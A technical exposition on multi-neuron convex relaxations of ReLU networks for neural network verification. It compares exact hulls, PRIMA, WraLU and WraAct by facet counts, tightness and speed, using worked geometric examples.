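| Triangle: x1 ≥ −1, x2 ≥ −1, x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | 3 | 8 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2; y1 ≤ 0.75x1 + 0.75; y2 ≤ 0.75x2 + 0.75; x1 − 2·x2 − y1 + 3·y2 ≤ 2; x2 − 2·x1 − y2 + 3·y1 ≤ 2 | 9 |

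One can check an entry by listing the hull's vertices and substituting them into the inequalities. Every vertex must satisfy every inequality. For a four-dimensional polytope, each facet's inequality must also hold with equality at four or more vertices that do not all lie in one plane.

For the square, the hull's vertices come from the nine input points whose coordinates are each −2, 0 or 2. Each input can take any value in its range regardless of the other, so the hull is the product of the two neurons' triangle relaxations and has 3 + 3 = 6 facets. Similarly, the hull over a k-dimensional box has 3k facets, all from triangle relaxations, so relaxing the neurons jointly is no tighter than relaxing them separately.

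The ReLU hull of the diamond has five vertices, which come from the diamond's four corners and the origin. These five points lie in four dimensions and do not share a hyperplane, so they form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, which has five facets. Each facet contains every vertex except one. For example, the facet given by the joint constraint excludes the origin, and the facet given by y1 ≥ 0 excludes the vertex from (2, 0).

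Cutting the diamond with x2 ≤ 1.2 replaces the corner (0, 2) with (0.8, 1.2) and (−0.8, 1.2), and also creates a vertex at (0, 1.2), where the new side crosses the line x1 = 0. The joint constraint remains because the cut leaves part of each diagonal side in place. The new upper facet is the top line of the second neuron's triangle, with l = −2 and u = 1.2. The cut is not a facet, because it follows from this line and y2 ≥ x2.

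The triangle has corners (−1, −1), (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Its boundary crosses the axes at (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the origin is the eighth point. In the lower right quadrant, where y1 = x1 and y2 = 0, the facet x1 − 2·x2 − y1 + 3·y2 ≤ 2 becomes x2 ≥ −1, the bottom side of the triangle. In the upper left, where y1 = 0 and y2 = x2, it becomes x1 + x2 ≤ 2, the slanted side. In each of the other two quadrants, it touches the graph at only one point. The facet contains four vertices, which come from (3, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 3) and (0, 2).

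Symmetry explains most of the difference between these hulls. On the graph of the ReLU, 2·yi − xi equals |xi|. Substituting 2·yi − xi for |xi| in the definition of the diamond gives the joint constraint, and the same substitution in |x1| ≤ 2 gives the top line of the first neuron's triangle. If X stays the same whenever any input changes sign, its sides come in mirrored sets, and each set produces one upper facet. No other upper facets are needed, because any point that satisfies these inequalities is an average of points on the graph that have the same absolute values but different signs. The square has two mirrored sets and the diamond has one. The triangular input region lacks this symmetry, so its sides don't form mirrored sets, and its hull needs extra facets to connect them.

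The diamond is a smaller copy of the square turned by 45 degrees. Changing the size does not affect the number of facets, so the difference between six and five facets is due to orientation alone. Of the four shapes, the triangle has the fewest input constraints but the most hull facets.

Tightening the input polytope can increase or decrease the number of facets of the hull. The diamond lies inside the square, and its hull has one fewer facet than the square's. Cutting the diamond tightens the input further but adds a facet to the hull.

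### General limits on the number of facets

McMullen proved the upper bound theorem in 1970, showing that no polytope has more facets than a cyclic polytope with the same dimension and number of vertices. For v vertices, the maximum is v(v − 3)/2 facets in four dimensions, the dimension of a two-neuron hull, and v(v − 4)(v − 5)/6 in six dimensions, the dimension of a three-neuron hull. In 2k dimensions, the maximum grows roughly as v^k.

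In most of the worked examples, the hull has far fewer facets than this limit. The theorem's limit is 27 for the square, 14 for the cut diamond and 20 for the triangle, but their hulls have 6, 6 and 9 facets. Only the diamond reaches its limit of 5. The gap widens with dimension. The hull of a three-neuron box has 27 vertices and 9 facets, while the limit is 2,277 facets.

The theorem therefore gives little information about any particular neuron group, but it shows that a manageable number of vertices does not guarantee a small number of facets. The number of vertices can also grow exponentially with k. For example, the ReLU hull of a box has 3^k vertices.

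### What it costs to find the facets

Computing an exact hull requires converting between two descriptions of a polytope, its inequalities and its vertices. The verifier starts with the inequalities of X and adds the sign conditions for each region, which is easy. It then finds the vertices of each region and attaches the outputs to them. It combines the regions by merging their vertex lists, which is also easy. Finally, it must convert the merged list back into inequalities for the LP solver.

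These conversions are usually done with the double description method, which keeps both a list of inequalities and a list of vertices. It adds one inequality at a time and updates the vertices after each addition. Suppose it has the diamond and adds x2 ≤ 1.2. The method discards the corner (0, 2) because it violates the new inequality. The edges from that corner to (2, 0) and (−2, 0) cross the line x2 = 1.2 at (0.8, 1.2) and (−0.8, 1.2), which become new vertices. To go from vertices to inequalities, the method adds one vertex at a time and updates the inequalities.

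In higher dimensions, a new inequality can separate many vertices from many others, and each connected pair across the split may produce a new vertex. Müller and colleagues note that each step can create quadratically many vertices, so the total can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The lists can also become very long partway through the calculation and shrink by the end. The order in which inequalities are added affects this, but *Incremental Convex Hull Algorithms Are Not Output Sensitive* proves that for some families of polytopes no order keeps the intermediate sizes polynomial.

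Other exact algorithms avoid this problem, but they must still list every facet. Müller and colleagues cite an algorithm by Chazelle whose running time for v vertices in d dimensions grows as v log v + v^⌊d/2⌋. For a group of k neurons, d is 2k, so the exponent is k. With the dimension fixed, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, because a polytope can have about that many facets under the upper bound theorem.

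### The input polytopes that verifiers use

The tightest convex relaxation of a whole layer would be the hull of all its neurons together. For a layer of 200 neurons, this hull is a polytope in 400 dimensions, and it would have 3^200 vertices even if the input were only a box. Verifiers that use joint constraints therefore work with small groups of neurons.

Ideally, the input polytope of a group would contain exactly the values that the relaxation of the earlier layers allows. Computing it means projecting a polytope with thousands of variables onto three or four of them. The standard procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes one variable at a time by pairing every inequality that bounds it from above with every inequality that bounds it from below. If 100 inequalities split evenly, removing one variable leaves 2,500. If those split evenly too, removing a second leaves more than 1.5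 million. Many of these are redundant, but identifying them takes further work. Müller and colleagues describe exact projection as generally intractable because the polytope has too many dimensions and constraints.

Finding how far the polytope extends in one direction is much easier. Verifiers use a fixed set of directions and bound the inputs in each. The simplest choice is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. An octahedral input also bounds sums and differences of neurons. It has one inequality for each way of giving the neurons coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, except all zeros.

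| Neurons in the group (k) | Box: 2k inequalities | Octahedral input: 3^k − 1 inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 26 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 |

Singh and colleagues compute these bounds by back-substitution, the method that DeepPoly uses for single neurons. In the small network, x1 + x2 = (z1 + z2) + (z1 − z2) = 2·z1, which is at most 2. Adding the separate upper bounds of x1 and x2 would give 4. Similarly, x1 − x2 = 2·z2 is at most 2. The eight inequalities describe the diamond, and the four that bound x1 and x2 separately are redundant.

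For deeper layers, back-substitution also passes through the relaxed ReLUs. Singh and colleagues give the small network a second layer with two neurons, whose inputs are y1 + 2·y2 and y2 + 1.5. The first is at most 5 and the second at least 1.5, so bounding them separately only limits their difference to 3.5. Substituting the expressions before bounding gives a difference of y1 + y2 − 1.5. The upper lines of the two triangles bound y1 + y2 by z1 + 2, so the difference is at most z1 + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. This takes a few additions and no LP, but the verifier repeats it for each inequality, or 80 times for a group of four.

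An octahedral input usually contains points that the exact projection would exclude, so the resulting hull is looser but still sound. Singh and colleagues found that the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 gave the greatest precision in their experiments, and Müller and colleagues kept them for PRIMA as a good compromise between accuracy and complexity.

All four worked inputs are octahedral, so a verifier would describe each with eight inequalities. Three to five of the eight are needed, and the hulls have between five and nine facets. The number of input inequalities is therefore a poor predictor of the number of facets in the hull.

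The number of facets can vary much more for larger groups of neurons. If an octahedral input has the mirror symmetry described above and no redundant inequalities, its sides form one mirrored set for each non-empty subset of the k neurons, so the hull has 2k + 2^k − 1 facets. For two, three and four neurons, inputs with 8, 26 and 80 inequalities give hulls with 7, 13 and 23 facets. Real inputs are unlikely to be this symmetric, and the random polytopes that Ma and colleagues tested had hulls with hundreds of facets on average for three neurons and tens of thousands for four.

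### The first verifier to use exact hulls

Singh and colleagues introduced joint relaxation to neural network verification in 2019 with k-ReLU. Their verifier, kPoly, starts with DeepPoly's bounds and sorts neurons into separate groups, putting those with the largest triangles together because they have the most looseness to remove. It builds an octahedral input for each group, computes the group's exact hull with cdd, a program based on the double description method, and passes the inequalities to the LP solver Gurobi.

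Computing the exact hull was practical only for groups of two or three neurons. For groups of five, kPoly computes the hulls of all ten subsets of three neurons and combines their constraints. The result is looser than the exact five-neuron hull, which would have ten dimensions and be computed from an input polytope with 242 inequalities.

In the small network with the added second layer, the exact two-neuron hull lowers the upper bound on y1 + 2·y2 from 5 to 4, the true maximum. Singh and colleagues also measured the volume of the box that bounds the outputs of an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons. The volume was 4.5 × 10^14 with triangles alone, 5.1 × 10^7 with groups of two neurons and 3.0 × 10^5 with groups of three. Because the network has ten outputs, one per digit, groups of three made the range of each output about eight times narrower on average than triangles alone.

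With groups of two, kPoly proved robustness for 506 of the 950 test images that this network classified correctly, while DeepPoly proved it for 259. The gain was much smaller on networks whose training had made them easier to verify. On a residual network with more than 100,000 neurons, the number of images proved robust rose from 243 to 245 out of 290.

In another test, on the first 100 images for a small convolutional MNIST network, kPoly verified 20 with triangles alone and 35 with joint constraints. It still verified 34 when the groups were chosen at random, so the choice of groups mattered little here. The extra proofs took much more computation. The triangle version averaged 9 seconds per image, while the joint version averaged 477 seconds, although the second average covers the full set of 980 images for the same network.

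Most later methods approximate the hull. PRIMA and WraLU do this for groups of neurons, and *Support Triangle Machine* (2025) builds joint approximations from single-neuron ones.

### What joint relaxations can and cannot prove

Even if hulls took no time to compute, the bounds would not always be exact. Yuhao Mao, Yani Zhang and Martin Vechev prove this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (ICLR 2026). They consider an ideal verifier that computes the exact hull of each whole layer, using everything the relaxation of the earlier layers implies about that layer's inputs.

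The example has two inputs, z1 and z2, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes −z1 − 1.5·z2 − 0.5 and −z1 + 1.5·z2 − 0.5 and applies a ReLU to each. The possible outputs (y1, y2) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend from it along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |y1 − 1| + |y2 − 1|, which is never less than 1 on this set. But any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the function equals 0. The ideal verifier therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0.

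No constraint on a later layer can remove the false point, because each layer's relaxation must cover every point that the earlier layers' relaxations allow. Scaling up the final weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues prove that such networks exist for every input polytope.

Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not solve the problem in general either. Relaxing the whole network together gives exact bounds but amounts to solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing any fixed smaller fraction of the layers together, even 99%, can still produce arbitrarily large errors. Their proof inserts extra layers that copy their inputs, until no block of jointly relaxed layers connects the two parts of the network that cause the error.

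They also prove that any ReLU network can be rewritten, without changing what it computes on the input region, so that the ideal joint layer-by-layer verifier gives exact bounds. The rewritten network has extra neurons that carry the original inputs through every layer, so the last hull can relate the output directly to the input. This isn't a practical method, because the hulls may require too much computation. Rewriting cannot always make the triangle relaxation exact, because it relaxes each neuron separately. As Mao and colleagues note, Baader and colleagues showed in 2024 that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

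This last function also shows how few constraints a joint relaxation may need. For z1 and z2 between 0 and 1, the maximum is z2 + max(0, z1 − z2). The only unstable neuron has input x = z1 − z2, which lies between −1 and 1, and output y. The triangle gives y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which bounds the maximum by 1.5. If the relaxation also includes z2, which passes through the layer unchanged, the hull has four facets, one more than the triangle: y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 1 − z2 and y ≤ x + z2. The third gives the exact bound, z2 + y ≤ 1. The k-ReLU method would miss this inequality whatever the group size, because it groups only unstable neurons and there is only one here.

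Splitting the problem into cases is the other way to reach exact bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that joint relaxations need no more cases than there are activation patterns, which are the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that occur in the input region. They also state that single-neuron relaxations need at least that many. This second claim can only be true in the worst case, because one ReLU with inputs between −1 and 1 has two activation patterns, but its triangle relaxation gives the exact output range, 0 to 1, without splitting.

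## Two ways to approximate the ReLU hull, and how many constraints each produces

PRIMA and WraLU replace the exact ReLU hull of a neuron group with a slightly larger polytope that is still sound and takes far less time to compute. Both tools take inequalities that hold on part of the ReLU's graph and tilt them until they hold on all of it. PRIMA tries many combinations, and the number of constraints it produces is not known in advance. WraLU makes one new constraint from each constraint on the inputs, so a simple formula gives the number of new constraints.

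### PRIMA: split, lift and merge

Müller and colleagues call PRIMA's procedure the split-bound-lift method. It starts with the octahedral input polytope of a group of k neurons and has four steps:

1. Split the polytope by the sign of every input, which gives up to 2^k pieces.
2. Add one output variable, yi, to every piece. It equals xi in the pieces where xi ≥ 0, and 0 in the pieces where xi ≤ 0.
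3. Merge each pair of pieces that differ only in the sign of xi into one convex polytope.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next output until a single polytope remains.

Müller and colleagues illustrate this with the cut diamond, |x1| + |x2| ≤ 2 with x2 ≤ 1.2. Consider its left half, where x1 ≤ 0. In the upper quadrant y2 = x2, and in the lower quadrant y2 = 0. In the three-dimensional space of x1, x2 and y2, these two pieces look like a sheet of paper folded along the line x2 = 0. Their convex hull has five facets:

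- x1 ≤ 0
- y2 ≥ 0
- y2 ≥ x2
- 2·y2 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2
- y2 ≤ 0.375·x2 + 0.75

The right half is the mirror image of the left. PRIMA then adds y1, which equals x1 in the right half and 0 in the left, and merges the halves in four dimensions. The result is the exact hull, with six constraints.

A group of three neurons needs seven merges: four in four dimensions, two in five and one in six. If PRIMA added all three outputs at once, every merge would be in six dimensions, where it would be slower and less accurate.

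### How PRIMA merges two pieces

PRIMA approximates the merge with a partial double description method, which keeps all the vertices but may omit some inequalities. Omitting an inequality can only enlarge the polytope, so the result stays sound.

Müller and colleagues describe the calculation in a dual space, where vertices and inequalities swap roles, but it can also be described simply in terms of the original pieces. PRIMA tests each inequality of the first piece at every vertex of the second. It takes an inequality that holds at all of these vertices and adds a multiple of one that fails at one or more. PRIMA makes the multiple as large as it can while the sum still holds at every vertex, so the sum is tight at one of them. The sum holds on the first piece because both inequalities hold there, and on the second because it holds at all of that piece's vertices. PRIMA then swaps the two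 pieces, repeats the process and combines the results.

For example, the upper left quadrant of the cut diamond satisfies 1.2 − x2 ≥ 0 and x2 − y2 ≥ 0. The first inequality also holds in the lower left quadrant, but the second fails there at the vertex (0, −2), where x2 − y2 is −2 and 1.2 − x2 is 3.2. PRIMA can therefore add up to 1.6 times the second inequality to the first without making the sum negative at that vertex. Adding the full 1.6 times gives 1.2 + 0.6·x2 − 1.6·y2 ≥ 0, and dividing by 1.6 gives the last facet in the list above.

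The final merge produces the joint constraint in the same way. In the left half, 2 + x1 + x2 − 2·y2 ≥ 0 and −y1 ≥ 0 both hold, the second because y1 is 0 there. In the right half, only the first holds. Adding twice the second to the first gives 2 + x1 + x2 − 2·y1 − 2·y2 ≥ 0, which is tight at the right half's corners (2, 0) and (0.8, 1.2). Any larger multiple would exclude both corners.

Combining inequalities in pairs produces many redundant ones. To remove them, PRIMA records the vertices at which each inequality is tight, and deletes an inequality if another is tight at all the same vertices. This test never deletes a true facet. But if a facet is missing from the list, the test can delete an inequality that was excluding points outside the hull, which makes the approximation slightly looser.

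According to Müller and colleagues, the merge is exact in up to three dimensions. It probably becomes harder in four because a facet there needs more vertices. In three dimensions, three vertices determine a facet, so if it touches both pieces, two of the three can come from one piece. PRIMA can then find the facet by tilting a plane around the edge between those two vertices until it touches the other piece. In four dimensions, a facet needs four vertices, and two may come from each piece. PRIMA cannot find such a facet by tilting an inequality of either piece. For a group of three neurons, even the first merges are in four dimensions, so none of the merges is guaranteed to be exact.

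The time for one merge grows no faster than roughly v·c⁴, where v is the number of vertices and c is the number of inequalities. The number of new inequalities grows at most quadratically in c. For example, merging two pieces with 26 inequalities each produces at most 390 before pruning.

This limit applies to a single merge, and each merge works on the output of the one before, so the limit gives little idea of how many constraints PRIMA will produce in total. That number depends on the shape of the input polytope. Müller and colleagues measured it on about 360 groups of three neurons, taken from verifying one MNIST image on a network with five layers of 100 neurons. PRIMA produced 44 constraints per group on average, compared with 156 for the exact hull. Its polytopes were only about 5% larger in volume than the exact hull, while triangle relaxations alone were four times as large. PRIMA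 also computed the constraints about 200 times faster.

### WraLU: tilt each input constraint once

The lower facets of the hull, yi ≥ 0 and yi ≥ xi, are the same for every input polytope, so WraLU writes them down without any calculation. It builds the upper constraints by tilting the input constraints, one neuron at a time. For an input constraint a·x + b ≥ 0 and neuron i, Ma and colleagues consider two candidates:

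a·x + b ≥ β·yi  and  a·x + b ≥ γ·(yi − xi).

The first changes the constraint only where xi is positive, and the second only where xi is negative. WraLU sets β to the smallest value of (a·x + b)/yi among the corners of the input polytope with positive xi. A larger β would exclude one of these corners, while a smaller one would make the constraint looser than necessary. WraLU finds γ in the same way from the corners with negative xi.

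Usually at most one of β and γ is positive, because the original constraint is already tight at some corner and cannot tilt there. If one is positive, WraLU keeps the corresponding candidate. If both are zero, it leaves the constraint unchanged. Both can be positive if the input constraint is redundant, in which case WraLU subtracts both terms. It then moves on to the next neuron, starting from the resulting constraint.

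The hull also has vertices where the boundary of the input polytope crosses xi = 0, but WraLU does not need to check them. Both yi and yi − xi are convex functions of the input. A tilted constraint subtracts non-negative multiples of them from a linear function, so the gap between its two sides is concave. A concave function on a polytope is smallest at a vertex, so a constraint that holds at every vertex of the input polytope holds throughout it.

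WraLU finds the corners once and reuses them for every constraint. After that, the work is proportional to the number of corners times the number of input constraints. Finding the corners still requires the double description method, which can be slow, but for n neurons WraLU runs it in n dimensions rather than the 2n dimensions of the hull.

This shortcut requires a complete list of corners. If rounding errors make the program miss one, the smallest ratio may be too large, and the resulting constraint may exclude real behaviour of the network. Ma and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation in exact fractions if the geometry library reports an error or returns an abnormal number of corners.

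### WraLU on the diamond

The input polytope of the small network's hidden layer is the diamond |x1| + |x2| ≤ 2, with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). One of its constraints is 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The only corner with positive x1 is (2, 0), where the left side is 4 and y1 is 2, so β = 2. At (−2, 0) the left side is 0, so γ = 0. The constraint becomes 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 2·y1. Treating the second neuron the same way gives 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 2·y1 + 2·y2.

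| Input constraint | After the first neuron | After the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 2·y1 | 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 2·y1 + 2·y2 |
| 2 + x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2 + x1 − x2 ≥ 2·y1 | 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 2·y1 + 2·y2 |
| 2 − x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 2·y1 | 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 2·y1 + 2·y2 |
| 2 − x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2 + x1 − x2 ≥ 2·y1 | 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 2·y1 + 2·y2 |

WraLU turns all four input constraints into the same joint constraint. Together with the four lower constraints, that leaves five distinct constraints out of the eight it lists. The triangle relaxation needs six constraints and gives an upper bound of 3 on the network's output. In this example, WraLU's five constraints give the true maximum, 2.

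If WraLU receives all eight octahedral inequalities, it also turns the four redundant ones, −2 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2, into the same joint constraint. It then lists 12 constraints, of which still only five are distinct. Presolve can easily remove exact copies, so the solver may have fewer constraints to handle than WraLU lists.

WraLU also finds the exact hull of the cut diamond, outputting nine constraints, of which six are distinct. For a box with n neurons, it outputs 4n constraints, and removing the duplicates leaves the 3n constraints of the triangle relaxations.

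### The formula for WraLU's count

For n neurons and m input constraints, WraLU produces m + 2n constraints: one tilted version of each input constraint and two lower constraints per neuron. The original input constraints, of the form a·x + b ≥ 0, can be dropped because they follow from the tilted ones, whose right sides are never negative.

The order in which WraLU processes the neurons can affect the constraints it produces. Suppose the input polytope is a triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, −2) and (2, 2). The constraint 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 0 has slack only at (2, 2), where the left-hand side is 6. If WraLU starts with the first neuron, it uses all of this slack and gets 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 3·y1. If it starts with the second, it gets 2 + x1 + x2 ≥ 3·y2.

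A variant called WraLUX processes the neurons in both the original and the reverse order and keeps both sets of tilted constraints. The lower constraints are the same for both orders, so the total is 2m + 2n.

For octahedral inputs, where m = 3^n − 1, the counts are as follows.

| Neurons in the group (n) | Input constraints (m) | WraLU: m + 2n | WraLUX: 2m + 2n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
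| 3 | 26 | 32 | 58 |
| 4 | 80 | 88 | 168 |
| 5 | 242 | 252 | 494 |

The number of constraints grows only linearly with m, the number of inequalities describing the input, but for an octahedral input m roughly triples with each extra neuron. WraLU avoids the explosion in the number of hull facets, but m still limits the size of a group.

### What WraLU misses

WraLU never produces more upper constraints than there are input constraints, so it cannot be exact when the hull has more upper facets than that. Ma and colleagues show this on the triangle x1 ≥ −1, x2 ≥ −1, x1 + x2 ≤ 2, whose hull has five upper facets. WraLU produces seven constraints:

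- y1 ≥ 0 and y1 ≥ x1
- y2 ≥ 0 and y2 ≥ x2
- y1 ≤ 0.75·x1 + 0.75
- y2 ≤ 0.75·x2 + 0.75
- x1 + x2 ≤ 2

The two missing facets are x1 − 2·x2 − y1 + 3·y2 ≤ 2 and the same inequality with the neurons swapped. Reversing the order of the neurons gives the same seven constraints, so WraLUX misses both facets too.

Suppose a verifier needs an upper bound on 3·y2 − y1 + x1 − 2·x2. The true maximum is 2, which is the bound given by the first missing facet. With WraLU's constraints, the maximum is 2.75, at x1 = 0 and x2 = 2, where the relaxation allows y1 = 0 and y2 = 2.25 although the real ReLU gives y2 = 2. The verifier could therefore prove an upper bound of 2.5 with the exact hull but not with WraLU's constraints.

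WraLU misses this facet because of the sign of one coefficient. In the general form for upper facets, the missing constraint is

2 − x1 − x2 ≥ −y1 + 3·(y2 − x2).

The coefficient of y1 is negative, but WraLU only subtracts non-negative multiples, which is also what allows it to check nothing but the corners.

A merge like PRIMA's can produce the missing facet. The right half of the triangle, where x1 ≥ 0, satisfies 3·y2 ≤ 2·x2 + 2. This inequality fails in the left half at the corner (−1, 3), where 3·y2 is 9 and 2·x2 + 2 is 8. Adding y1 − x1 to the upper bound raises it by 1 at that corner and doesn't change it in the right half. The result, 3·y2 ≤ 2·x2 + 2 + y1 − x1, is the missing facet.

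### Constraint counts on random inputs

To compare the methods, Ma and colleagues generated random input polytopes for two, three and four neurons, in a simpler and a more complex version, and limited every input to between −5 and 5. The table shows the average number of constraints each method produced. The input sizes were calculated by subtracting 2n from WraLU's counts, which follow the formula m + 2n.

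| Neurons | Input constraints | Exact hull | Triangle relaxation | PRIMA | WraLU | WraLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12.5 | 6 | 12.3 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 20 | 13.2 | 6 | 12.7 | 24 | 44 |
| 3 | 33 | 393.5 | 9 | 52.8 | 39 | 72 |
| 3 | 87 | 347.3 | 9 | 52.3 | 93 | 180 |
| 4 | 72 | 38,034.5 | 12 | 281.8 | 80 | 152 |
| 4 | 264 | 38,717.3 | 12 | 301.4 | 272 | 536 |

WraLU produces far fewer constraints than PRIMA only when the input is simple. For three neurons, it produces 26% fewer with the simpler inputs but 78% more with the complex ones. For four neurons, it produces 72% fewer with the simpler inputs but only 10% fewer with the complex ones. For two neurons, it always produces more than PRIMA, and more than the exact hull needs.

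PRIMA's constraint count hardly changes because its program accepts only octahedral inputs, so Ma and colleagues had to enclose each random polytope in an octahedral one before running it. PRIMA's input therefore had at most 26 inequalities for three neurons or 80 for four, however complex the original polytope was. WraLU used the original constraints and tilted every one of them.

Many of the extra random constraints were probably redundant. For three neurons, the exact hull had slightly fewer facets on average with 87 input constraints than with 33. WraLU still produced a tilted constraint for each input constraint. Removing redundant input constraints first could shorten WraLU's list, but testing for redundancy also takes time.

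The input sizes in the table differ from those the paper appears to state, which are 3^n random constraints for the simpler version and 4^n for the more complex one. For four neurons, 3^n would give 81 random constraints, and adding eight limits on the inputs and eight lower constraints would bring WraLU's total to 97, but the printed count is 80. For three neurons, 4^n would give a total of 76, but the printed count is 93. All twelve counts for WraLU and WraLUX fit n³ and n⁴ random constraints respectively, plus 2n limits on the inputs. These formulas are inferred from the printed numbers, since Ma and colleagues do not give them.

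The difference matters most for large groups of neurons. Ma and colleagues report that WraLU and WraLUX can handle eight neurons within 10 seconds. If the same formulas apply to that test, its inputs had 528 or 4,112 constraints. An octahedral input for eight neurons has 6,560, so the test would not show that WraLU can process an octahedral input within 10 seconds.

### Tightness and speed on the same inputs

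Ma and colleagues also estimated the volume of each relaxation by sampling random points in a box and counting how many fell inside the relaxation. The next table shows results for the simpler inputs, with volumes as multiples of the exact hull's volume.

| Method | Volume, 2 neurons | Volume, 3 neurons | Time, 3 neurons | Time, 4 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | 1 | 1 | 381 ms | 596 s |
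| Triangle relaxation | 3.4 | 15 | 0.035 ms | 0.033 ms |
| PRIMA | 2.4 | 4.1 | 1.1 ms | 21 ms |
| WraLU | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.36 ms | 0.76 ms |
| WraLUX | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.53 ms | 1.0 ms |

For three neurons, WraLU's relaxation has about half the volume of PRIMA's and fewer constraints. WraLUX reduces the volume by another quarter but uses 72 constraints instead of 39. For four neurons, computing the exact hull takes about ten minutes, while WraLU takes less than a millisecond.

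PRIMA does much worse here than in the test by Müller and colleagues, where its volume was only 5% above that of the exact hull. In that test, PRIMA and the exact method started from the same octahedral input. Here, the exact method and WraLU used the original random polytope, while PRIMA had to use a larger octahedral polytope enclosing it. Most of PRIMA's extra volume therefore probably comes from this enclosure, not from its approximate merges. PRIMA's times exclude computing the enclosure.

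Inside a PRIMA-style verifier, WraLU also receives octahedral inputs, so it loses this advantage in tightness, but it still produces fewer constraints. Ma and colleagues ran both methods on a small MNIST network with 110 neurons. For groups of three, dividing their constraint totals by the number of groups gives about 26 constraints per group for WraLU and 48 for PRIMA. For groups of four, it gives about 80 and 195.

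WraLU's figures of 26 and 80 equal the number of octahedral inequalities, which suggests that the totals leave out the lower constraints. The verifier already has those from the triangle relaxations, which PRIMA always keeps alongside the joint constraints. So in practice, the verifier would add the diamond's joint constraint to the six constraints it already had, rather than use only the five that were enough.

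WraLUX also processes the neurons in a second order, so it produces more constraints than WraLU. For groups of three, it produces about 52 per group, slightly more than PRIMA, whereas WraLU produces fewer than PRIMA. For groups of four, WraLUX produces 160, still fewer than PRIMA's 195.

### Beyond the ReLU

Some networks use smooth, S-shaped activation functions such as Sigmoid and Tanh. Their hulls have curved sides, which would need infinitely many linear constraints to describe exactly, so any method can only approximate them. PRIMA splits the range of each input at a chosen point and bounds the curve on each side with one straight line above it and one below. The output can lie anywhere between the two lines, so the number of vertices doubles each time PRIMA adds an output variable. Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA computes the constraints for a group of three such neurons in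 about 10 milliseconds, while computing the hull of the pieces directly can take minutes.

PRIMA can also handle MaxPool, which outputs the largest of several inputs. PRIMA splits the input polytope according to which input is largest, so the output equals that input within each part.

Ma and colleagues outlined how to extend WraLU as well, for example to ELU, an activation function that equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones. If x lies between −2 and 2, a straight line from (−2, −0.86) to the origin lies above the curved part, and the line y = x continues from there. These two lines have the same bent shape as the ReLU, so WraLU can tilt input constraints around them, using y − 0.43·x and y − x in place of y and y − x. ELU never rises above the two lines, so every upper constraint that holds for them also holds for ELU. The lower side needs a separate two-piece bound,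 because ELU has no flat piece that WraLU can reuse.

Ma, Wang and Bai (2025) developed this into WraAct in *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions*. WraAct bounds each activation function with functions made of two linear pieces, called double-linear-piece functions, and approximates the hulls of those. It covers Sigmoid, Tanh and MaxPool, and its project page also lists GeLU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU.

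Compared with PRIMA's method, WraAct is on average 400 times faster, and its approximations are 150 times tighter by the paper's measure. It also produces 50% fewer constraints, averaged over different cases, but such a figure can depend heavily on the inputs. On random ReLU inputs, WraLU produced 72% fewer constraints than PRIMA in one test and 78% more in another.

WraAct's tighter approximation also led to more proofs. WraAct verified more than 40 of 100 test images, up to 20 more than PRIMA, while single-neuron relaxations verified fewer than 10. It took less than a minute per image on residual networks with about 22,000 neurons.

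## How constraints add up over groups and layers

A joint relaxation covers one group of neurons, but the LP contains the constraints of every group in every layer. The total number of rows is

R = B + Σ gᵢ·cᵢ,

where gᵢ is the number of groups in layer i and cᵢ is the average number of joint constraints per group in that layer. B is the number of base rows, which the LP would contain even without any groups.

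The base rows come from the affine layers and the single-neuron relaxations. Müller and colleagues give each stable ReLU one exact equation and each unstable ReLU both its triangle and its joint constraints. A layer with n neurons, u of them unstable, therefore contributes n affine equations, n − u equations for stable ReLUs and 3u triangle rows, for a total of 2n + 2u base rows. The small network's hidden layer has 8, and the four input limits and the output equation bring the total to 13, as before.

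B grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The number of groups can grow much faster, because one neuron can belong to many groups.

### How many groups fit in a layer

A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three. At 26 constraints each, using all of them would add 4.2 million rows for that layer alone. PRIMA limits the number with three parameters:

- The group size, k, is the number of neurons in each group.
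- The partition size, n_s, limits which neurons can meet. PRIMA sorts the neurons by the area of their triangles, cuts the list into sets of n_s neurons, and forms groups only within a set.
- The overlap, s, is the largest number of neurons that any two groups may share.

With s = 1, two groups can share one neuron but never a pair, so each pair of neurons appears in at most one group. One hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs. A group of three uses up three pairs, so there can be at most 1,650 groups. A group of four uses up six, which leaves room for at most 825. (For groups of three, the exact maximum is 1,633. Each neuron has 99 possible partners and every group uses two of them, so one partner is always left over.)

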